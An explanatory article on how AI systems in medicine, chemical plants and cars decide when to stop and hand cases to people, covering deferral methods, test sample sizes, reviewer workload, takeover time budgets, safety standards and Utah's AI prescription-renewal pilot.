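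A single threshold of 0.95 would sometimes prevent a worthwhile handoff and sometimes force an unnecessary one. With q = 0.04, the software would clear the patient at an expected cost of 40, although a handoff would cost about 24. With q = 0.90, it would have to hand over at a cost of about 47, although reporting a collapse would cost 10. The handoff cost is so high in the second case because the radiologist might overlook a collapse that the software has found. If she never erred, the two thresholds would be 0.98 and 0.80.

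### Learning to defer

The cost rule uses one error rate for the radiologist, but her accuracy varies from case to case, as the software's does. Suppose the software has a 90% chance of being right about each of two images. The radiologist would read the first correctly 98% of the time, so a handoff makes sense. The second shows a faint pattern that people tend to overlook, and she would read it correctly only 70% of the time. Because the software's score is the same for both images, a threshold on that score sends her both.

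Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer in 2018 to take account of the person as well. Developers train a rule that sends each case to whichever of the two is expected to do better. They need cases with the person's answer as well as the correct one, and they look for the combination of classifier and rule with the lowest total loss:

$$L=E\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\}+r(x)\,(\mathbf{1}\{m\ne y\}+c)\big]$$

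Here f(x) is the software's answer, m is the person's answer and y is the correct one. The rule r(x) is 1 for a handoff and 0 otherwise, and c is the penalty for a review as a fraction of the penalty for an error. Each case adds to the total either the software's error or, after a handoff, the person's error plus the review penalty. Because the formula includes both possibilities, training can focus on improving the software's answers in cases the person doesn't handle well.

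Software is trained through small adjustments, and a count of errors gives little guidance because a tiny adjustment usually changes no answers. *Consistent estimators for learning to defer to an expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces the count with a smooth measure that leads to the same best rule when there is enough data. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists later work on better-calibrated deferral and on sharing cases among several experts. All such methods fit the rule to particular people's past answers, so a hospital may have to retrain it if the staff change.

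CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research presented in July 2023, was a simpler version for hospitals that cannot alter the AI tool they have bought. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), it needs only the tool's confidence score, the clinician's reading, and whether disease was present, as established by a biopsy or other follow-up, for each training case. A few hundred cases are typically enough, and CoDoC does not use the images. It learns how accurate the tool is compared with clinicians at each score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). It then accepts the tool's reading at very low and very high scores and sends the middle range to a clinician. Because CoDoC decides from the score alone, it handles two images with the same score the same way, even if a clinician would find one much easier to read.

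On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than commonly used clinical workflows and missed no cancers that those workflows had found. In separate simulations in which the tool sometimes acted alone, clinicians read two-thirds fewer cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as purely theoretical because it used only historic data. The clinicians had read the images in their ordinary work, without knowing that a machine had picked out the difficult ones, and might perform differently if they knew. By 2026, researchers were asking the same question about AI agents that search a patient's records and write a report.

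### How many test cases a claim needs

Whatever method produces the threshold, the developer then has to show that answers above it are reliable. Suppose the software answers n test cases and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were ε, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below ε, the developer needs enough cases to make that probability 5% or less:

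$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This gives roughly 3/ε cases.

| Claim, with no errors seen | Threshold fixed in advance | Best of 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1% | 299 answered cases | 597 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 answered cases | 5,989 |

A single error among the answered cases raises the first figure from 299 to 473. These figures count only answered cases, so software that answers 40% of the cases it receives needs about 750 test cases to produce 299 answers.

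The last column shows how many cases are needed when a developer chooses and tests a threshold on the same cases. A developer who tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances of a lucky result. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of such a result by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each threshold and roughly doubles the number of cases needed. If the developer instead chooses the threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another, no correction is needed because only one threshold is tested on the second set.

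When there are some errors, the developer can calculate an upper bound on the selective risk, the error rate among answered cases. The bound is the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a bound of this kind to search for the best threshold. On ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while classifying almost 60% of the images. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five, which would be too generous for a diagnosis.

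### How a low error rate can hide missed patients

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill. The software clears 6,000 patients as healthy, including six who are ill, and hands over the other 4,000.

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{6}{6000}=0.1\%\qquad\text{share of the ill missed}=\frac{6}{100}=6\%$$

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.1% error rate is low mainly because so few patients were ill. Of every 100 ill patients, the system misses six and sends the other 94 to a radiologist. If she misses 3% of those, the hospital misses about nine of the 100 in total.

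A hospital that wants to limit missed cases has to base the size of its test on the number of ill patients. To claim with 95% confidence that the software wrongly clears fewer than 1% of ill patients, the hospital must test it on 299 of them and find that it clears none. If 1% of patients are ill, a random sample would need about 30,000 people to include that many. Developers can instead collect confirmed cases from several hospitals, but those patients may be sicker or easier to diagnose than the ones the software will be used on.

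Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, can set a threshold directly from such a group. The developer chooses a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, such as 1 for each ill patient the software clears and 0 otherwise. The method then picks the lowest threshold λ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

n is the number of patients used to set the threshold, R̂(λ) is their average loss, B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. With 199 ill patients, B = 1 and a target of 5%, the threshold may let the software clear nine of them, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The extra term guards against a lucky sample. Selective risk would not work as the loss here, because it can rise with the threshold, as it did with the ten X-rays earlier.

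The result limits only the expected loss averaged over the many samples the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from one particular sample can lead to a loss above 5%. The bounds on selective risk provide a stronger guarantee, that the chosen threshold meets its limit with, say, 95% confidence, but they usually require more data or more halts.

A method can meet its accuracy target overall but miss it badly for a rare class. In a July 2026 benchmark, Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, the method TRUECAM uses to list possible answers, on 15 public datasets, including hospital admissions, card fraud and truck failures. The target was for 90% of lists to contain the right answer. With a single cut-off for all cases, only 30.5% of lists for the rare, high-stakes class did. The common class was so large that the method could reach the overall target even if few of the rare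 class's lists contained the right answer. Using a separate cut-off for each class raised the rare class's figure to 92.2%.

The worst example came from Scania trucks, where air pressure system failures made up 1.7% of the records. With one type of model, a single cut-off put the right answer on the list for 0.8% of failures. Separate cut-offs raised this to 89.8%, and the researchers' full method handed over 34.1% of cases to technicians. Across all the datasets, separate cut-offs raised the share of cases handed over from 12.5% to 38.3%, so the protection required considerably more staff time.

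The savings that Singh and colleagues report are harder to rely on. They give the average cost of their main comparison method as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another. They also report an average cost of only 0.021 for a version that hands over 71.9% of cases, on a scale where a false alarm costs 1. That is possible only if a review costs almost nothing (less than 0.03).

All these guarantees assume that the test cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and a new patient could equally well have been in the test. A new scanner can break this assumption immediately. Singh and colleagues warn that a fixed cut-off may then fall short of its target, and that a cut-off based on fewer than 50 cases of the rare class is unstable even without such a change. Updating the cut-off as new results arrive can help if someone establishes the correct answers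 for the new cases.

### Testing the system together with its reviewers

A hospital that wants to know how many patients get a correct result has to count the reviewers' work as well as the software's. READY, a test procedure from the company Scale AI, does this with a simple sum. If the system answers a share c of cases and is right on a share a of those, and reviewers get a share aₕ of the remaining cases right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

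$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h$$

In September 2026 Chatrath and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 AI agents that audit hospital records. A typical question was whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the patient's record, gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers randomly split 750 cases in half. On one half they chose the threshold that needed the fewest reviews to reach the 76% reliability target plus a margin of five percentage points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the 76% target.

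| Agent | Right without review | Sent to review | Reliability | 95% lower bound | Lowest reviewer accuracy to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | never qualifies |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

The first column comes from the half of the cases used to choose the threshold, and the other columns come from the second half. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its stated confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either, but it met the target on the second half by only 0.2 points, too little to rule out luck. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target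 sent every case to a person.

Across a range of targets, 95% of the frozen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it. A threshold that barely meets a target on the cases used to choose it often does so partly by chance, and much of that advantage disappears on new cases.

Chatrath and colleagues also show why comparing models at a single reliability target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence ranked its verdicts better, yet Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to review and MiniMax sent 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold made it 11 points more reliable than the target required, which meant sending more cases to review.

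READY's main weakness is that no human reviewed any of the halted cases. The researchers instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, on hard and easy cases alike, and every result depends on that assumption. Sonnet 5's threshold would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, but the threshold for GPT-5.6-Luna, another agent in the test, needed 89.0%, which leaves almost no room for error. The assumption also means that no threshold in the test could raise reliability above 90%.

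A target of 76% is also far too low for most clinical decisions. Judging from the figures, about 16% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 would release without review were wrong. The results support the method, which requires developers to state a target and test a frozen threshold on new cases, more than they support letting any of these agents work alone. A hospital could improve on the test by having its own staff review the halted cases and using the staff's measured accuracy in the formula.

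### When the threshold halts more cases than staff can review

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer is available for every halted case. If a threshold of 0.95 halts 100 cases a day and the radiologists can review only 60, the backlog grows by 40 a day. After five days, 200 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three days unless someone moves it up the list.

Singh and colleagues state the condition for avoiding this. If λ cases arrive each day, the software halts a share r of them, and each of k reviewers can handle μ a day, then the load must stay below one:

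$$\rho=\frac{\lambda r}{k\mu}<1$$

In the example ρ is 100/60, or 1.67. Even a load just below one can cause long delays, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the standard queue model, with one reviewer working round the clock at an average of 60 cases a day, cases arriving at 40 a day would spend an average of 72 minutes waiting and under review. At 57 arrivals a day, the average would be eight hours. For a collapsed lung, a correct reading after eight hours may be little better than a wrong one, so R should include the harm caused by delay.

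The hospital could lower the threshold until only 60 cases a day are halted. If that takes a threshold of 0.90, the software will answer some cases that would cost less to send to a radiologist. With h = 0.03 and E = 1,000, the cost rule would justify a threshold of 0.90 only if a review cost 70, but a review costs 20. An image that scores 0.91 has an expected cost of 90 if the software answers and 50 if the radiologist does. This difference is a reason to hire another radiologist or to use the software on fewer patients.

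Some systems could make this adjustment automatically. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing a higher error rate when too few reviewers are available, so that the software halts less often. The statistical guarantee then holds only for that higher error rate. A hospital that does this should set a maximum error rate in advance, since otherwise its patients would get the least protection on its busiest days.

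### Auditing the answers nobody checked

Once the software is in use, the hospital learns much more about needless halts than about missed ones. The radiologist reads every halted case, so she can see how often the provisional answer was right. When the software wrongly clears a patient, no one looks at the image, and the hospital discovers the error only if the patient returns or another doctor notices it. Staff who judge the threshold by experience will therefore tend to think it too strict.

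The remedy is to have a radiologist read a random sample of the answered cases without first seeing the software's answers. If the software answers 6,000 cases a month and she checks 300 of them, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the true error rate is 1%, but only about a one in four chance when it is 0.1%. In the example of the 10,000 patients, such an audit would have nearly a three in four chance of finding none of the six missed patients. A month without any errors found is therefore good evidence against a high error rate but weak evidence against a low one. After ten such months, with 3,000 cases checked, the hospital could claim an error rate below 0.1%, provided nothing important had changed during that time.

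An audit can find more errors by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose that five of the six missed patients were among the 1,000 answers closest to the threshold. If the radiologist checks 150 of those and 150 of the other 5,000, her chance of finding at least one missed patient rises from about a quarter to more than half. The hospital must then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, because each checked case represents about seven answers in the smaller group and about 33 in the larger one. It should still check some high-scoring answers, because after a distribution shift the worst errors may have scores of 0.99.

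A hospital can detect some problems without knowing the correct answers. If the software used to halt on 40% of cases and now halts on 25%, either the patients or the confidence scores have changed. The hospital can check the halt rate daily and reserve the slower audit for finding out why it changed. A steady halt rate is weak evidence of safety because accuracy can fall without affecting the scores.

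When an audit shows that the threshold is wrong, the hospital needs new cases to test a replacement. In READY, developers may not adjust a failed threshold and retest it on the same cases, because those cases would then have been used to choose the threshold. Under the same procedure, developers can recalculate the threshold from saved results if only the reliability target, the cost of a review or the assumed accuracy of the reviewers has changed. If the definition of a correct answer changes, they must score the saved work again. If the AI system is updated or the group of patients changes, they must run and test everything again, even if the threshold stays at 0.95.

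## What the system must do when it stops

When the hypothetical hospital's software halts on an X-ray, the patient's situation is unchanged except for the delay. Now suppose software controls the valves of a distillation column, a tall vessel in which a chemical plant separates liquids by boiling them. If the software stops sending instructions, liquid keeps flowing in and steam keeps heating it. Something else must then set the valves, so the designers must decide before the controller runs how it will respond to a low confidence score.

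| Response | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | Someone can supply it in time, and the answer could change the result |
| Hand over to a person | A qualified person can accept the case before harm occurs |
| Hold the last setting | Conditions are steady enough for the old setting to stay safe until someone takes over |
| Revert to a simpler controller | The simpler controller works under the present conditions, not just normal ones |
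| Move to a safe state | Such a state exists, and the machine can reach it without the software that has stopped |

Diagnostic software usually only needs to ask for input and hand over. A controller may need several responses in sequence, such as switching to a simpler controller while an operator is on the way, then shutting the unit down if nobody comes. Whether shutting down is safe depends on the machine. A distillation column is safe with its feed and steam shut off, but stopping a ventilator endangers the patient who depends on it.

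A controller can also hold its last setting by accident. If its computer crashes, the valves may stay where it last put them, and a frozen controller looks much like a steady one on the operator's screen. The usual protection is a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when the controller's regular signal does not arrive.

### Asking before handing over

When software stops and hands a case to a doctor, it may lack only one piece of information, such as a heart tracing that nobody uploaded. Requesting the tracing might save the doctor's time. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested how language models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more piece of information and deferring to a clinician.

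Each model saw 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the facts about 50 patients from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset, which made 200 test cases. The models were not told how much information remained. A model that chose to ask a question picked one from a list of those still unanswered, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to diagnose or defer.

| Model | Diagnosed at once | Asked | Deferred |
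|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. A clinic that switched from GPT to Gemini would see far fewer handoffs for the same patients. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models at their providers' defaults.

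In a further test on Qwen alone, the researchers took 105 cases where it had asked a question that the record could answer, and compared the effect of that question with the effect of one picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 71 cases after its own question and in 60 after the random one. Of those diagnoses, 46 (65%) and 40 (67%) were correct, so its accuracy was about the same. Its own questions may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but the difference was too small to establish that, and there is no good evidence that they made it more accurate.

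The other test compared the three options with a plain choice between diagnosing and abstaining.

| Outcome in 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked for a fact that did not exist | not possible | 25 |

With all the facts available, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two among 50 cases, but in 25 of those cases Qwen asked for more information when there was none left, and the case stopped with no diagnosis and no handoff to a clinician. A working system would need a rule that hands over the case when a request has gone unanswered for a set time. With such a rule, Qwen would have handed over 92 of the 200 cases, or 46%, compared with 31.5% when it could not ask. Clinicians would have had considerably more work, and the number of wrong diagnoses would have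 fallen by only two.

Yang and Wu caution that DDXPlus gives the right diagnosis for each patient but does not say whether the system should have deferred to a clinician. Nobody has established which cases a clinician should have received, so the experiment cannot show whether a given deferral was appropriate. The patients were also synthetic, and each came with a list of questions that were sure to have answers, unlike a real patient. The results are better evidence that models differ in when they stop than of which model stops at the right time.

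### A time budget for a chemical unit

A controller that stops has to allow for how fast the process will move without it. Suppose that the software on a distillation column keeps the liquid at the bottom at a level of 50%. A separate safety system shuts the unit down at 80%, and liquid would damage the column at 95%. Each percentage point is 0.1 cubic metres. Cold rain then upsets the balance, and 0.2 cubic metres more liquid arrives each minute than leaves. If the valves stay as they are, the time until the shutdown is

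$$t_{\text{trip}}=\frac{(80-50)\times0.1}{0.2}=15\text{ minutes}$$

A successful handoff has to fit into that time:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{accept}}+t_{\text{adjust}}+t_{\text{effect}}<t_{\text{trip}}$$

Suppose the confidence score takes one minute to fall below the threshold, the operator takes another five minutes to accept control and two to adjust the valves, and the column takes ten minutes to respond. That adds up to 18 minutes, so holding the last setting would end in a shutdown even though no one made a mistake.

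A simpler controller could provide the missing time. If it could not balance the column in the rain but could halve the excess, the level would rise by one point a minute after the halt instead of two.

| Minutes | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | The rain starts and liquid begins to build up |
| 1 | 52% | The score falls below the threshold, the simpler controller takes over and an alarm sounds |
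| 3 | 54% | The operator silences the alarm and studies the readings |
| 6 | 57% | The operator accepts control |
| 8 | 59% | The operator finishes adjusting the valves |
| 18 | 69% | The adjustment takes full effect and the level stops rising |

The level would now not reach 80% until minute 29, so the operator has 11 minutes to spare. The simpler controller has to start from the current valve positions, because a sudden jump in its first instruction would disturb the process a second time.

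The system should keep calling until someone takes control, even if an operator silences the alarm at minute 3, because silencing it does not mean accepting control. The operator may want time to think or may have three other alarms sounding. If nobody has accepted by minute 17, it is too late for a manual correction to prevent the shutdown, since adjusting the valves and waiting for the column to respond take another 12 minutes. The plant's rules should require a call to a supervisor well before then, and an orderly shutdown once that point has passed. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which a liaison council of three Japanese ministries wrote for petroleum and chemical plants, note that restarting a plant after an unexpected shutdown is expensive even when there was no accident, so a warning is most useful if it comes early enough for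 staff to stop the plant by the normal procedure.

If nobody responds, the safety system closes the feed and steam valves at 80%. It needs its own level sensor, logic and means of closing the valves, because it must also work when the controller is wrong but its confidence score stays high. In that case the controller never halts, the simpler controller never takes over and the level rises by two points a minute from the start. An ordinary level alarm at 65% would sound after seven and a half minutes, leaving the operator another seven and a half before the unit shuts down at minute 15. A correction takes at least 12. The safety system can prevent damage here only because it responds to the measured level rather than the controller's confidence score.

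The controller also needs a rule for resuming control of the valves. If it resumed whenever its score rose above the threshold, control could pass back and forth every few seconds while the score hovered around 0.90. Designers can require a higher score to resume than to continue, perhaps 0.95 for ten minutes, and have the operator agree to the change.

The five minutes allowed for acceptance is the least certain number in the budget, because an operator may be at the other end of the unit or may not have set these valves by hand for a year. A plant can measure how long acceptance takes by switching the controller off during a drill, and it should budget for the slow results rather than the average.

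### Learning controllers in Japanese plants

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business that became ENEOS Materials. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the AI, which learned on a simulator through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. Almost all the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements.

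At first, the AI only advised operators. The same Japanese council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes a system that calculated settings within the equipment's safe operating range and showed them to an operator, who decided whether to use them. According to Yokogawa (2022), before the companies connected the AI to the valves, they checked it against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and then against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

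The AI controlled the column directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators only had to monitor it, and the products met the standards for shipment. The existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place. The plant's main control system, which works together with emergency shutoff devices and fire protection, also stayed in place. The companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, but the announcement does not describe those plans.

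The AI resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI had run for almost a year without observed problems, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C, and had used 40% less steam than manual control. The announcement also states that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later customer account from Yokogawa, reports that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model still worked and the engineers improved it anyway, but readers cannot treat the year of operation as a test of one unchanged model.

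In the customer account, the AI set two valves that operators had always adjusted by hand because the plant had failed to automate them by conventional means. Staff told Yokogawa that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI" and return to the normal control system, which for these two valves meant manual operation. They also said that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time, whereas the AI does. The fallback was therefore harder than it sounds, and a plant that relied on it would need an operator who could still adjust the valves by hand at short notice.

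During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because they were nervous when it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Their caution was reasonable, but in the time budget above, a call for permission could easily use up the minutes that the simpler controller had gained. An operator who is responsible for a column needs clear authority to stop its controller without asking.

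None of these announcements mentions a confidence threshold or reports how often anyone stopped the AI. Yokogawa defines this kind of controller as one that can handle, to a certain extent, situations it has not met before, which is nearly the opposite of a system that halts when a situation is unfamiliar. The record shows that a learning controller can run a difficult part of a plant for a long time with conventional safety systems around it, but not whether the controller could detect situations it could not handle.

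A design by the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks comes closer to a confidence halt. The council's summary lists two safety aims for it: to keep the AI's output within a safe operating range, and to warn the operator with the message "this is an unknown field" when the plant has moved outside the conditions covered in training. The developers also had to limit how often the system wrongly treats unfamiliar conditions as familiar, which would be a missed halt. The summary doesn't specify whether the AI gives up control after the warning or continues while the operator considers it.

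This partnership has since used AI to run larger units at the Kawasaki refinery. ENEOS (2023) announced that an AI system had run a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023, more economically and efficiently than manual operation. A crude oil distillation unit followed in January 2024, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists 24 key operating factors to control in the crude unit and as many as 930 sensors to monitor. Taking over such a unit by hand involves more than setting two valves, and the operator needs to know which of the 24 factors the AI was changing and why.

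The physical arrangement of these systems makes a clean stop easier. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written for Yokogawa and one of its subsidiaries, explains that the company's AI runs on a separate station, which exchanges data with the plant's control system over a standard link. Staff can disconnect the station and leave the control system running. The control system needs the watchdog to detect when the link fails.

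### Inspecting pipes from photographs

Visual inspection gives designers more freedom, because a part that the software is unsure about can usually wait. A factory can divert the part into a bin, and a pipe can be left in place. Pipes corrode easily where they rest on beams, and Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC developed a system that grades photographs of these places. Grade A means the pipe needs a response, B means it needs follow-up, and C means there is no problem. Engineers look at the photographs graded A or B and decide whether to visit the pipe.

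The grade divides the work as a confidence score would, though it isn't one. Grading a corroded pipe C is equivalent to missing a halt, and grading a sound pipe A or B is equivalent to halting needlessly. In its summary, the council asks the developers to minimise missed corrosion and keep false alarms "within certain limits", but it gives no rates for either, so readers can't judge from it how well the system did.

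The summary records that inspectors continued to patrol the pipes in parallel with the software, which protects the plant from a wrong C grade. It adds that if engineers do not confirm the C grades, the assessment must use a different assumption about how far people can prevent an accident. A plant that ended its patrols to save money would remove its only check on the pipes the software had cleared.

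### What safety standards ask for

The time budget relied on a separate safety system to act when everyone else had failed. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets out how to show that such a system is reliable enough. *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System* explains that the standard uses a numerical measure of risk reduction and covers the whole life of the equipment. Engineers work out what could go wrong in the plant and its control system, and how serious it would be, before they specify the protection.

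Safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4, measure how reliably a safety system acts when it is needed. For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, level 2 means that it fails between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the times it is needed. Suppose that the column's controller halts ten times a year in conditions that need a person, and that the operator misses one of the ten. The safety system then has to act about once a year, and at level 2 it would fail about once every 100 to 1,000 years. If the operator missed half of the alarms, the system would have to act, and would fail, five times as often. These estimates leave out the times when the controller is wrong but does not halt.

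It is much harder to show that a learned model meets such a level, because its failures depend on the situations it encounters and not on parts wearing out at a known rate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers the question more fully and discusses designs in which, as in the example above, a conventional supervisor limits the AI's output to a safe range or switches to a simpler component when it detects a problem. The report only gives guidance, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

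The Japanese guidelines divide the work in the same way, assuming that interlocks independent of the AI protect the plant. They set no safety target for software that predicts when equipment will wear out, because its only purpose is to make maintenance more efficient. They warn that each plant has to check this assumption for itself. It would fail, for example, if staff began skipping inspections because the software had raised no alert.

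The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from January 2027, covers machines whose control systems can change their own behaviour by learning. These systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The regulation does not require a confidence threshold or specify how long an operator has to respond. It does require an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. This gives manufacturers a reason to use AI to optimise the machine and leave the safety function to conventional equipment.

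### Ten seconds to take over a car

UN Regulation 157 is one of the few rules that state a takeover time. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver attends to something else. The first version, adopted in 2020, limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, a warning for the driver to take over. It must keep driving in the meantime. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. An attentive driver can complete the handoff by taking hold of the steering wheel. If no one responds, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, normally braking at no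 more than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault.

At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres a second, so the full sequence takes

$$10+\frac{36.1}{4}\approx19\text{ seconds}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 36.1\times10+\frac{36.1^2}{2\times4}\approx524\text{ metres}$$

If the driver does not respond, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops about 14 seconds and 200 metres after the system demands that the driver take over. When the system can foresee the event, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires it to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help. A sleeping driver therefore delays the handoff, but the system keeps control of the car.

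A car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger from the traffic behind it, which is why the regulation uses the term "minimum risk". The ten seconds limit when the car may begin to stop, but they don't prove that a driver who was reading can understand the road in that time.

The regulation ties the demand to events and failures rather than to a confidence score. A manufacturer that used a score as one of the triggers would have to set the threshold high enough that the system could still drive safely for another 19 seconds after the score fell below it. Tests would therefore have to measure both how often the system is right while its score is high and how well it drives after the score falls.

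## Medical systems that hand over uncertain cases

A system that renews prescriptions has far more time for a handoff than one that drives a car, because a patient who needs more blood pressure tablets can usually wait a day for a doctor. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions, the first known project of its kind in the United States. Doctronic, which also sells video visits with doctors, makes the software. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

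According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements for the pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

### What makes the Utah system stop

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The software also checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If everything fits clinical guidelines,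 the software recommends a renewal.

Part 3B of the company's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, sets out when a case goes to a doctor. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can send any renewal back to one. The software must escalate a case if the information conflicts, if the patient's condition suggests the drug may be causing complications, or if clinical complexity "exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". Under other parts of the proposal, a case also goes to a doctor if it falls outside guidelines or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

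The agreement gives no number for these thresholds and does not mention a confidence score. The software may well calculate one, since *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors* (Salivio, 2026) reports that it escalates any case that triggers "uncertainty flags". But unless the score is published, outsiders cannot check whether it ranks cases correctly or work out how many more cases a stricter threshold would stop. Some of the other triggers are fixed rules. For example, a case goes to a doctor if the dose on the label differs from the dose in the pharmacy record, however confident the software is about everything else.

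If the software cannot identify the patient, match the name on the label or read the prescription, it tells the patient that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support rather than referring them to a doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a mismatch in a patient's identity is one of the conditions that make these systems hand a case to a person. Under the signed Doctronic terms, that person would work in technical support, and a patient who had run out of tablets would still need to find a clinician.

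### Whether the first 250 reviews were in total or per drug class

Part 3C of the proposal reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

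In January, Salivio and the Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed text instead sets one total of 250 patients for the whole system. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello, also describes the rule as covering the first 250 patients.

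The state later changed the rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The January reports therefore match the current rule but not the signed agreement.

The change matters most for riskier drugs that few patients take. The list includes apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. If patients renewed all 190 drugs equally often, only about four of the first 250 prescriptions would be for one of these three. By the earlier formula for test cases, even 250 error-free reviews of a single group would show only that its error rate was probably below 1.2%.

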